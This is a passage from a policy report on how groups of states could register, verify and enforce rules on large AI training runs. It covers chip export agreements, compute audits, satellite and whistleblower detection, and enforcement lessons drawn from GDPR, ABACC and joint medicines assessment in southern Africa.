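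These precedents show that giving states ratings can change their behaviour, but both systems have the support of the United States. They also deal with things that officials can locate, such as aircraft, which have to land at airports, but a model can answer customers from a server anywhere. The import ban would be even harder to apply, because customs officers cannot tell whether a car's designers used an uncertified model. A regional group should limit the ban to AI models and the services that provide them.

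The United States is a larger problem because it has no federal law on training runs. A European group that applied its standard honestly would have to exclude the models that most of its businesses use. The group could accept the state laws of California, New York and Illinois as sufficient, but none of them requires a register of runs. Certification would therefore work better on smaller countries that might host foreign developers than on the United States, where most of those developers are based.

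### Denying chips to states without rules

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would apply pressure before a cluster exists. He models it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members may export certain nuclear material and equipment only to states that accept international safeguards. An international AI agency would set the safeguards for training runs and check whether states followed them. Only states that complied could buy large quantities of the most advanced chips, and others would have to change their rules first.

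Belfield argues that the agreement would need only a few active members at first, because the companies that control the critical steps in the chip supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Belfield adds that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because each generation soon becomes outdated. He would exempt small-scale computing, and he and his colleagues estimate that the chips the agreement would cover make up less than 1% of all high-end chips.

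He expects the supplying states to take part out of self-interest. They would not want a country to become a "compute haven", where developers train models without the oversight that applies elsewhere. Such a country would weaken the members' security and take business from companies that follow their rules.

Belfield acknowledges several objections. Buyers might smuggle chips, find ways to train with fewer of them, or develop their own. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent losing access, and dividing states into those that may buy and those that may not would attract the same criticism as the nuclear treaty. China might see the agreement as hostile, although he points out that the agreement would offer China a way to regain access, which current export controls do not.

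Later evidence weakens his answer on smuggling. In 2024 he could cite assessments that diversion was small. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total and enough for 41 clusters the size of the example's. The estimate is very uncertain, but even the low figure would fill 18 such clusters. Strict controls can make chips scarcer and more expensive for a large, determined buyer without keeping its training runs below 10^25 FLOP.

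A ban on new exports would also leave existing chips in place. If E already had 16,000 suitable chips when the group cut it off, it could still complete the example run in 49 days, and repeat it for as long as the chips worked. E would fall behind the largest developers, but its runs would still exceed a fixed threshold. E could also use chips in other countries remotely, as ByteDance does in Malaysia, so the agreement would have to cover cloud customers as well as the countries that receive chips.

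Few regional groups could run this plan alone. Europe has ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, but no equivalent of Nvidia or TSMC. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* discusses how middle powers might use such positions if the United States tried to stop them from building their own frontier model. If Washington imposed tariffs or blocked chip exports, the middle powers could threaten to hold back Dutch machines or South Korean memory. Leicht doubts they will have the political will. A government unwilling to take that risk for its own model is even less likely to take it to enforce another state's register of training runs. Belfield's plan could be powerful with American support, but without it the supplying states would probably use their position to defend themselves instead.

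### Relocation outside the group

Developers can respond to any rule based on where training takes place by training somewhere else. They might rent chips in a state outside the group for a single run, build a data centre there, or move the whole company. These options take very different amounts of time, and renting should worry the group most because it is the fastest.

The example run uses about 19 million chip-hours, which would cost $38 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A register entry might take an employee a few days to prepare, and avoiding that work would not justify moving the data and engineers' work to an unfamiliar cluster. But a 60-day wait for a licence would cost another $46 million if the developer had already rented the 16,000 chips and could not use them for anything else. A comparable cluster in E would then look attractive, if one were available.

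A state cannot quickly create a cluster of 16,000 advanced chips, because it has to obtain the chips and the electricity. The Economist gives the average wait for a grid connection as two years in the United States, three in India and Britain, and three and a half in Germany and South Korea. It also cites a Carnegie Endowment finding that a nine-month delay harms a data centre's finances nearly as much as doubling its lifetime electricity bill. A developer that built outside the group to avoid a delay of weeks under the agreement would usually face a delay of years instead.

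Those figures also explain why relocation is a smaller danger for Europe than for some other regions. Most large runs already take place outside Europe, so few developers would need to leave. Malaysia or the Gulf states could lose tenants as soon as contracts ended, because many of their data centres serve companies from elsewhere. Even where few developers would leave, governments that want more data centres may fear that a licence would discourage new ones, particularly while others are trying to attract them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

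Developers have less reason to relocate if the group's rules apply based on where a model is sold as well as where it is trained. A developer that moves its run from A to E but keeps selling in A gains nothing if both grounds lead to the same duty. It escapes the duty only by giving up the group's market or keeping the model for itself. The group can still reach some of those runs through suppliers, since a cloud company with an office in A has to obey A's rules on large customers even if the chips are in E.

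Some developers may move to a group of states with stable rules. In March 2026 Leicht published a roadmap for US allies hoping to attract a frontier laboratory after Anthropic's conflict with the US government. Registering training runs under predictable rules would be a small burden for a company that feared sudden orders from its own government, but the company would still need chips and power in its new location.

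A group that has to choose which states to recruit should start with neighbours that have spare chips and a grid connection. Such a state may have no AI developers of its own and little interest in regulating them. But once it joins, the same rule covers the easiest alternative site for training, and the state's officials can enter data centres that the other members could reach only through customers and suppliers.

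## How declared and undeclared runs are checked

Officials who can enter a data centre still have to confirm that each declared run used the amount of computation its developer stated, and to find any runs that nobody declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a system of checks is only about as reliable as its weakest part, because violators will choose the route least likely to be detected. An authority that examined every registered run but never looked for undeclared ones would spend most of its time checking honest companies.

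### Testing the declared figure

Suppose the developer of the example run reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, when the run used 2.7 × 10^25. An authority could check the reported figure in five ways.

| Check | What it can establish | What the developer reveals | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the developer's own figures agree | Model size, amount of data, hardware | Yes |
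| Cloud records | The most computation a customer could have used | Little that the cloud company does not already know | Yes, where the law gives access |
| Electricity records | How much power a site used, and when | The scale and timing of its work | Yes for whole sites; sensors on individual chips are still research |
| Chip counts and inspection | How many chips are on site | Location, layout and capacity | Yes, if inspectors can enter |
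| Re-running samples | Whether the recorded training steps produced the model | Parameters, data and code, unless a secure facility protects them | Only on small models |

The easiest check to start with is a review of the developer's documents. The AI Act requires providers to record the computation used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the hardware and parameter estimates with an energy-based estimate, and treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. That margin is too wide for runs near a threshold, because a developer could cut its parameter figure to a third, leave the hardware figure unchanged and still pass. The hardware and parameter methods normally agree far more closely, so a much smaller gap should require an explanation.

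A developer could understate a run's compute without detection by falsifying all the figures consistently. If it claimed 100 billion active parameters instead of 300 billion, and 16 days of training instead of 49, both formulas would give about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing documents cannot detect this kind of fraud.

A finished model's test results provide some independent evidence, because an authority can use them to make a rough estimate of the training computation without seeing any trade secrets. Better algorithms and distillation distort that estimate, so it can justify further questions but proves little by itself.

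Cloud companies keep better evidence, because they bill customers by the number of chips and hours used. If their records show that the developer rented 16,000 well-connected chips for 49 days, and the chips ran at the usual 20% to 60% of peak speed, they performed between 1.4 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The reported figure could be true only if the chips were unusually slow or spent much of the time on other work, and the developer would have to show which. These records are less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same firm.

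Cloud companies' records are also hard for Europe to obtain, since about 75% of data centres are elsewhere. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers request these records from their cloud companies and submit them as proof. A regional group could make this mandatory for any developer that sells models to its members' residents.

Electricity meters give similar evidence. The example cluster draws about 16 megawatts, if each chip and its share of the equipment needs one kilowatt. Over 49 days it would use about 19 gigawatt-hours, compared with 6 for the 16 days that the developer claims. The meter cannot show whether the other 13 gigawatt-hours went into training or into answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues describe sensors that would measure the power, temperature and electromagnetic signals of individual chips or racks, so that the readings could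 be compared with the declared work. Keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor on every AI chip in a data centre, and some of the methods for interpreting the readings do not exist yet.

### Inspections and chip counts

Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips immediately. They would visit data centres, compare the chips with the declaration and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Baker and colleagues would also have inspectors check a building's design during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to confirm that it has no hidden rooms.

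A count shows how much computation a site could perform, but not what it did. An operator can also log all its chips' activity to show that too little chip time is left for an undeclared run. This is hard because the log must be nearly complete. The example cluster reaches 10^25 FLOP in 18 days, or 5% of a year, so its operator would have to account for more than 95% of the available chip time. An operator with 100,000 similar chips would have to account for more than 99%. Baker and colleagues think external sensors suit rules under which a small undeclared share does not matter much, but in a very large data centre a small share is enough for a run above the EU's threshold.

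Inspections raise the same secrecy concerns as detailed register entries. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, warns of significant resistance for that reason. Inspectors can expose less by recording only the number and type of chips and leaving detailed floor plans on site.

### Re-running part of the training

The most direct test is to repeat some of the training and compare the results. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a procedure in which the developer divides a run into segments with equal numbers of training steps. For each segment, the developer saves the model at the start, a list of the data used, and the parameters at the end. It then publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the saved files, which would no longer match if anyone altered them. A random draw selects the segments to check only after the fingerprint is published,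 so the developer cannot prepare just those segments. The checker restores the model saved at the start of each selected segment, repeats the steps on the same data, and measures how far the result is from the recorded one.

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the checker tests k of them at random, the chance of missing every false one is about

(1 − f)^k.

If 10% of segments are false, an authority that checks 44 segments has a 1% chance of missing the fraud. If the example run had 4,400 segments, those checks would repeat 1% of the training, or 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP. An authority with 1,000 chips like the developer's could do that in about eight days.

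The formula assumes that there are many false segments. A developer could present a long stretch of hidden training as a single segment, and a random sample would probably miss it. Checkers would therefore also have to test the first segment and any in which the model changed unusually fast. Baker and colleagues note that developers may be able to fake records of training that never took place, and that countering this requires further tests. The EU's count includes computation used to generate synthetic data, but repeating the training steps doesn't measure that computation.

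Honest repetitions of training rarely match exactly, because small numerical differences build up when many chips work in parallel. *OVIG* (2026) therefore allows a margin, based on experiments, for harmless variation. *OPEN-1B* (2026) needs no margin because it makes a whole run exactly reproducible, but it publishes the model, its data and the training recipe, which few commercial developers would accept. An ordinary computer also cannot repeat the entire run, so many participants have to share the work.

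The method in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour and occasionally repeats the training. The paper reports that this added little work for the developer in tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The example model has 300 billion active parameters, 150 times as many as the largest model tested. Until someone shows that the method works at that scale, a regional agreement should not depend on it. Cryptographic proofs of the whole computation are further from practical use. *OVIG* describes them as still too costly for routine large-scale training.

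The other obstacle is secrecy, because a checker needs the parameters, data and code to repeat the training, and these are a developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster" that both sides protect. The checker would supply and run the machines, and the developer would control what information left the building, perhaps only a pass or a fail. Some AI chips also have a security feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program without seeing each other's data. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could break the current versions.

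Chips might eventually produce reliable records of their own work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree sharply about whether this could work between states. The most optimistic expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

### Finding runs that nobody declared

An undeclared run may take place in a data centre already known to the authorities. If the developer rents the chips, the cloud company is the obvious source of information about the run. Erben and colleagues discuss rules that would require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, including who ultimately owns them, as banks already do to prevent money laundering. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a stricter version, in which a developer notifies the authorities before training and the cloud company confirms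 the notification before providing the chips. A developer could still divide its order among several companies, so one office would have to receive all the reports and add them up.

Developers that own their chips do not appear in such reports. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three make the high-speed memory those chips need. Factory records would not cover chips already in use, so the owners of those chips would have to declare them and accept random inspections.

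Koopmanschap and Barten's study of July 2026 reports that Epoch AI had used public sources to locate facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and to trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so a government with legal powers could probably locate many more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unexplained, which would still be enough for 62 clusters the size of the one in the example.

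#### Satellite images and power data

Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, detection is reliable above about 10 MW, enough to power chips with the combined performance of roughly 10,000 H100s. A facility of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

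The 10 MW limit comes from one study, whose image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and none below it. The limit also holds only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that deliberate concealment could make even facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips impossible to rule out.

The 16,000 chips in the example are 60% above the limit, so satellite images should reveal the cluster if it is not disguised. But the same run on 8,000 chips would take 98 days and draw about 8 MW, which is below the limit. A cluster of 3,000 chips could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 96 days while drawing only about 3 MW, so satellite images are a poor way to enforce that threshold. They would work better at 10^26 FLOP, because a four-month run of that size needs about 24,000 such chips and 24 MW. Developers can also spread training over many small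 sites, which weakens any method that relies on finding one large building.

Power data can narrow the search because a data centre's demand hardly changes at night, when most shops and offices use less electricity. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, so an authority would need other evidence to tell them apart from data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW (probably too low) and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Four or five states could visit every unexplained 10 MW site on their territory, but not every building that uses 0.1 MW, about as much as a supermarket.

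#### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a run that leaves no public trace, and a large run involves many of them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The lists probably leave out many others who could report a violation, such as data-centre staff.

The EU's whistleblower directive already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Baker and colleagues would also let employees see, in confidence, some of what their company has declared, so that they could recognise false statements. Inspectors would meet staff regularly in person, making it harder for a company to silence its employees, and could offer rewards for reporting.

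Governments could set up a whistleblower programme quickly, because it needs no new technology. Nobody can say in advance how well it would work, since a company might tell only a few loyal people about a run. Baker and colleagues also warn that fewer people will know about each run if AI takes over more of the work. Even so, whistleblowers may be the best chance of learning about a model that a company trains on its own chips and keeps for internal use.

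### Where the checks fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail before the other controls do. If better algorithms force governments to lower their thresholds, inspectors can still monitor the chips they know about, but a small cluster will then be enough for a violation, and small clusters are much harder to find. They assess only technical feasibility, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, any of which might stop a check long before technical limits do.

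Scher and Thiergart had already reached a compatible view, which is why they prefer tracking chips. Baker and colleagues also treat satellite images only as a supplement, but they are more hopeful about detecting small clusters because whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip do not depend on a building's size. Koopmanschap and Barten in effect reply that small sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer records. On the evidence so far, they are probably right about sites with a few hundred chips. But a violation that reaches 10^25 FLOP within a few months still takes thousands of chips, which someone has to buy and install.

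The studies disagree more about chips that inspectors can already see. Koopmanschap and Barten think existing methods are enough to control these chips, since inspectors could shut down a whole site if they could not verify its work. Baker and colleagues expect developers to find ways around the technical checks until research improves them, and Scher and Thiergart say most methods need years of development, although physical access can often substitute for them. A treaty that bans large runs might justify a shutdown, but a group that only keeps a register could hardly switch off a data centre over incomplete records. The two more cautious studies are therefore the better guide for a register.

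All three studies, however, deal with governments that may be trying to deceive each other. A regional authority would mostly check companies in states that want the checks to succeed. It could demand records, question staff and punish lies, none of which a foreign inspector can easily do in a hostile country. This advantage would disappear if a member government protected its national developer.

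### What a group can do alone

On its members' territory, a group needs no outside permission to collect documents, cloud and electricity records, customs data on imported chips, and whistleblower reports. It can inspect data centres under its own laws and buy commercial satellite images of the whole region.

For a run in E, the group can demand records from a developer that sells in its market, but it cannot check them on site. Complete factory records for chips would have to come from companies and governments in the United States and Taiwan. Small states would probably depend on larger allies for intelligence about hidden sites, and those allies might share only what suited them. The group should therefore record which entries its own inspectors have confirmed and which rest on a developer's word.

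The regional body could start by checking the documents for every entry and comparing them with cloud or electricity records. Inspectors could then visit a random selection of sites and any site where the figures did not match. Setting up a trusted cluster to re-run training could wait until someone had tested this method on much larger models.

### ABACC and pooled inspectors

Argentina and Brazil have run a small inspectorate of this kind, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), since 1991. It checks that both countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine ones, so neither country has to rely on what the other reports about itself. ABACC says 98 inspectors carried out 119 inspections in 2025, under a system that covered 75 facilities.

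ABACC's inspectors are not permanent staff, unlike Euratom's, who work for the European Commission. *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) reports that inspections and visits in 2023 took 874 inspector-days, including travel and preparation, which is roughly the work of four full-time employees. Two countries can therefore keep a large pool of specialists without paying for a large organisation. According to NTI, a nuclear-security organisation, the agency's tasks include designating the inspectors and evaluating their inspections.

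During a visit, inspectors compare a site's records with its reports, count and weigh items, take samples, and check seals and surveillance cameras. ABACC's permanent technical staff then review the inspectors' written conclusions. If a discrepancy remains, the staff may refer it to a commission that represents both countries. A country that has broken the agreement must correct the violation.

A, B, C and D could each lend ten specialists from their existing regulators and hire a few permanent engineers to plan visits and review the results. A team from B, C and D would inspect sites in A. It would compare purchase records with the register, count the chips in randomly chosen racks and check cameras and power meters. Officials from A could accompany the team but would not decide whether the site passed.

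Foreign inspectors have less reason to overlook a violation by A's leading developer, but they may have a reason to help its competitors in their own countries. The group could reduce that risk by restricting what inspectors may copy and barring them from working for a competitor for several years afterwards. The Argentine-Brazilian nuclear inspection system, whose inspectors also see sensitive technology, has lasted for more than thirty years. But it has only two members, and their nuclear programmes are similar, so each state has about as much to lose if the other misuses what it learns. In an AI group with one large developer, that developer's home state would carry most of the risk.

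ABACC's rules would also suit a field whose methods change quickly. The two countries would have to amend their treaty to change the basic principles, but the commission can update the detailed procedures. An AI group could write inspectors' right to enter a data centre into its agreement and let a committee revise how inspectors count chips or test records.

Outsiders do not have to trust Argentina and Brazil to check each other through ABACC, because the International Atomic Energy Agency takes its own measurements at their sites and reaches independent conclusions. No equivalent agency exists for training runs. Until one does, the group could invite an AI institute from a non-member state to repeat a few inspections each year and publish whether it agreed with the results.

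## How enforcement capacity changes the outcome

Inspections achieve little unless an authority acts on what the inspectors find. If a developer has understated the size of a training run, officials must build a case, defend it in court and be ready to fine a company that may be important to their economy. Two groups of states can therefore adopt the same rule and get very different results.

### Powers, means and willingness

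Enforcement capacity consists of powers, means and willingness. Powers are what the law lets an authority do, such as demand documents, enter a data centre, fine a developer or halt a run. Means are the staff, expertise, information and money it needs to use those powers. Willingness is its readiness to use its powers against a particular company, even if a powerful government objects.

An authority can have one of these without the others. The UK's AI Security Institute has means but few powers. The British science ministry says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers (DSIT, 2026). Those agreements are voluntary, so the institute could not fine a developer that withdrew from one. The African Medicines Agency had the opposite problem. Its founding treaty took effect in November 2021, but it had no director general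 until 2025.

Strong enforcement powers can be useless if the regulator lacks information. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The Commission can demand documents about an incident only once it knows the incident happened.

A shortage of staff affects each duty differently. Under registration, entries go unchecked, but developers still file them and officials can check them later. Under notification, a warning may go unread while the run continues. Under licensing, developers must wait or, if the law treats silence as consent, they start runs that nobody has reviewed.

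Suppose a licence review occupies eight specialists for 60 days. An authority with 40 specialists can handle five reviews at once and about 30 a year. If ten developers apply on the same day, five of them wait 60 days for their reviews to begin. An authority with eight specialists would review the applications one at a time, and the tenth developer would wait almost 18 months.

### When a fine deters a developer

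Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion is thinking of training a model without the licence that states A, B and C all require. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €1.2 billion. Skipping the licence would gain it €500 million, mostly because it could release the model earlier. A developer that cares only about money complies if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that an authority catches it and imposes the full fine, F the fine and G the gain. Here p must exceed 500 ÷ 1,200, or about 42%.

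The authorities in A and B each have a 60% chance of catching the developer and fining it in full. The authority in C has a 10% chance, perhaps because it has few staff or ministers want to attract AI companies.

| Who may act | Chance of the full fine | Average fine | Is the developer deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the home authority, in A or B | 60% | €720 million | Yes |
| Only the home authority, in C | 10% | €120 million | No |
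| Any of the three authorities | About 86% | About €1.03 billion | Yes |

If only the home authority may act, the developer settles in C and comes out €380 million ahead on average. The two capable authorities make no difference, because neither has a case to bring. If any of the three may act independently, the developer escapes only when all three fail, so the chance of a full fine is

1 − (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.856.

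This calculation assumes that the developer knows the chances, keeps the €500 million whether or not it is caught, and pays at most one fine. It ignores reputational damage and a possible sales ban, which would both make non-compliance less attractive. It also assumes that the authorities succeed or fail independently of one another, which is unlikely if they all rely on the same false documents.

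The result does not depend on independence, however. Even if B and C never caught anything that A had missed, the chance would still be 60%, above 42%. The most important factor is that at least one capable authority can act against a developer based in C.

The size of the fine matters as much as the chance of being caught. If the authority normally imposed a quarter of the maximum fine, or €300 million, it would not deter this developer even if it caught every breach, because the developer would gain €500 million. If the authority could confiscate that gain as well as impose the maximum fine, the chance of being caught needed to deter the developer would fall from 42% to 29%.

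Letting all three authorities act also has drawbacks. Three parallel investigations need three teams, and the developer must answer three sets of questions. An innocent developer is also more likely to be wrongly found in breach. If each authority had a 5% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one would make it would be about 14%. The authorities might also leave the work to each other. If all three reduced their efforts until each had only a 16% chance of finding a real breach, their combined chance would be too low to deter the developer.

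The three authorities could save effort by investigating one at a time and stopping after the first fine. Against a guilty developer, this would take 1.56 investigations on average instead of three, with the same 86% chance of success. But if each investigation lasted 15 months, a case that went through all three authorities would take almost four years.

Registration is much easier to enforce than licensing because an honest developer gains little by ignoring it. If skipping the entry saved €1 million in staff time, a one-in-1,200 chance of being caught would be enough to deter the developer, and even C's authority could achieve that. A developer that hides a run to avoid a licence has far more to gain, so a group that adds licensing to its register will also need to enforce the register more strongly.

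### Data protection and the home authority

The EU has applied a version of the home-authority rule since 2018 under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). National authorities enforce the GDPR and must cooperate in cross-border cases through a "one-stop shop" (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). The authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads the case. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, a country of about five million people, so the Irish authority leads many of the largest cases.

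Ireland's data protection authority started slowly. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that the authority had sent its European counterparts draft decisions in only four of 164 major cross-border cases. The authority disputed this account of its work, and it later imposed some of the largest fines in Europe. By January 2025 it had issued about €3.5 billion of the €5.9 billion in GDPR fines, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

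Other countries' authorities were responsible for a good part of that total. The lead authority must show them its draft decision. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles the dispute. Ireland first proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. After the board intervened, Ireland fined it €225 million in September 2021. In 2023 Ireland's draft decision on Meta's transfers of data to the United States contained no fine. The board required one, and Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion.

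Ireland's defenders say the investigations are difficult, the companies contest every step, and a hasty decision may not survive in court. Companies have appealed most of the largest Irish fines, and they do not have to pay while an appeal is pending. A lack of staff may explain the early delays, but it does not explain why Ireland proposed much lower fines than its counterparts wanted in cases it had already finished investigating.

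France's enforcement of the EU's cookie rules resembles the case in which any authority may act. Those rules are in a separate law with no one-stop shop, so the French authority did not have to wait for Ireland. It fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million over cookies at the end of 2021.

The comparison with the invented developer is imperfect because many technology companies moved to Ireland before the GDPR existed, attracted by low taxes and an English-speaking workforce. Weak enforcement was at most one reason to stay. But the countries in the group still ended up in the same position, with one national authority responsible for the cases that mattered most to all of them.

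In 2025 the EU responded by adopting a regulation on GDPR procedure, which applies from April 2027. National authorities will normally have 15 months to complete a cross-border investigation, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. The WhatsApp case took about 33 months. The deadlines should help when an authority is merely slow, but they do not give it more investigators or make it more willing to impose large fines. They would also be too long for training runs, since the example run lasts 49 days.

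Marcelin notes that the Commission alone supervises and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so a developer cannot choose a lenient national authority. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the capacity of one office in Brussels.

### The AI Office and its British counterpart

The AI Office has strong powers but a small team to use them. Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, a New York Times article published in The Indian Express on 27 September 2026, also puts the unit's staff at about 40.

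Staff counts from the week the Commission's powers took effect are slightly lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which relies partly on Politico, gives 37. The differences could reflect new arrivals or different ways of counting.

There is a larger discrepancy in the recruitment figures. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that 38 additional people would begin monitoring AI companies. If all of them had joined the safety unit, it would have had nearly 80 staff by September, rather than the roughly 40 reported later. The additional people may have gone to other units or not yet started, or AP may have described the existing team as new. The later figure is safer to use.

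If those 40 people concentrated on the ten to twenty most advanced models, each model would have two to four people. They would have to read safety reports, question developers, check estimates of computation, commission tests and prepare court cases. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, citing the researcher Théophile Touzet, reports that about 35 people work on the most powerful models, and says the work will probably need more than 150.

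Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for even more staff, over 200, in an article written about six months before the rules on these models began to apply. He counted about 85 people in the office at the time, around 30 of them working on the AI Act. The office has grown considerably since then, but its safety unit is still far smaller than either man considers necessary. Neither estimate is based on a published calculation of how long each task takes, so they are better evidence of a shortage than of its exact size.

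Britain has built a larger technical team. DSIT reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. Mint's opinion article *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and the budget of the equivalent American agency at $10 million. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026.

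The staff numbers exaggerate the gap in some respects. Many of the British institute's employees do research, and a regulator can partly rely on research done by others. The AI Office also has about 100 people outside its safety unit, some of whom work on models. However, the AI Office has a smaller technical team and must also prepare fines and defend them in court, which the institute does not have to do.

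Money explains part of the difference. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) reports that the British institute started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two employees had left the office for the institute that year. Dagens PS attributes much of the slow recruitment to rigid EU pay scales that cannot compete with industry salaries. According to tportal, the safety unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, while it had to prepare for enforcement.

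The Commission's willingness to enforce is harder to judge. The Indian Express reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and her colleagues discussed in September whether stricter regulation would have economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries did not follow. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the US government might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. Since the Commission's powers took effect, Voss has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like (quoted in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

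Other evidence suggests that the EU is willing to enforce its rules despite American opposition. AP reports that in the week before the new powers began, the EU fined large technology companies billions of euros under other laws, even though such fines had angered President Trump. The Commission has also sent formal questions to leading American developers. It has not yet had to decide whether to take a popular American model off the market, which would be a much harder test.

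### Delays in the member states

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on AI systems. Each member state had to name its authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most states were behind schedule one week before the deadline.

By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's public list contained contact points for eight of the 27 states, according to Marcelin. 高 describes these as the only states that had notified the Commission, but a state could have notified it without yet appearing on the list. An April copy of the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* names Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. It marks the choices of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as awaiting final adoption, so only five states had a final contact point listed.

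Some of the missing states have since caught up. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that Germany has passed its national law and made the Federal Network Agency its central supervisor. But the delays had already affected the law. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the amending regulation cites slow progress in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

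The delays did not stop the duty to notify large models, because the Commission enforces it, but they are a warning to any group that wants national authorities to license training runs. To name a contact point, a government needs an official and an email address, though it may first have to settle which ministry is in charge. Licensing requires people who can evaluate an unfinished model, and there are far fewer of them. *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that limited capacity and differing national structures already risk making enforcement of the AI Act inconsistent, and that officials see no quick solution.

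### Joint medicines assessment in southern Africa

Small regulators can do difficult technical work together, as several in southern Africa have done with medicines. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began jointly assessing applications for new medicines in 2013 under a scheme called ZaZiBoNa. It later opened to the rest of the 16-member Southern African Development Community.

A company applies in each country where it wants to sell a medicine. One national authority writes the first assessment and another reviews it. Assessors from the participating countries then meet to agree on a recommendation. They also share factory inspections. Each authority then decides for itself whether to approve the medicine, so no country gives up its legal powers.

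The scheme assessed several hundred applications in its first decade. Countries with experienced assessors do most of the scientific work, while those with fewer can take part and learn from it. But countries do not have to act quickly on a joint recommendation, and some companies have waited a long time for national approval after the assessors finished. Sharing expertise therefore removes one cause of delay but does not speed up slow national decisions.

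The African Medicines Agency is meant to extend such cooperation across the continent. African Union leaders adopted its treaty in February 2019, and it took effect once fifteen states had ratified it. The agency will coordinate joint assessments and support national regulators, which will keep the power to approve medicines. Its slow start suggests that it was easier to begin as ZaZiBoNa did, with four countries that had working regulators sharing their assessors. The agency had to find a headquarters, staff and money after its treaty was in force.

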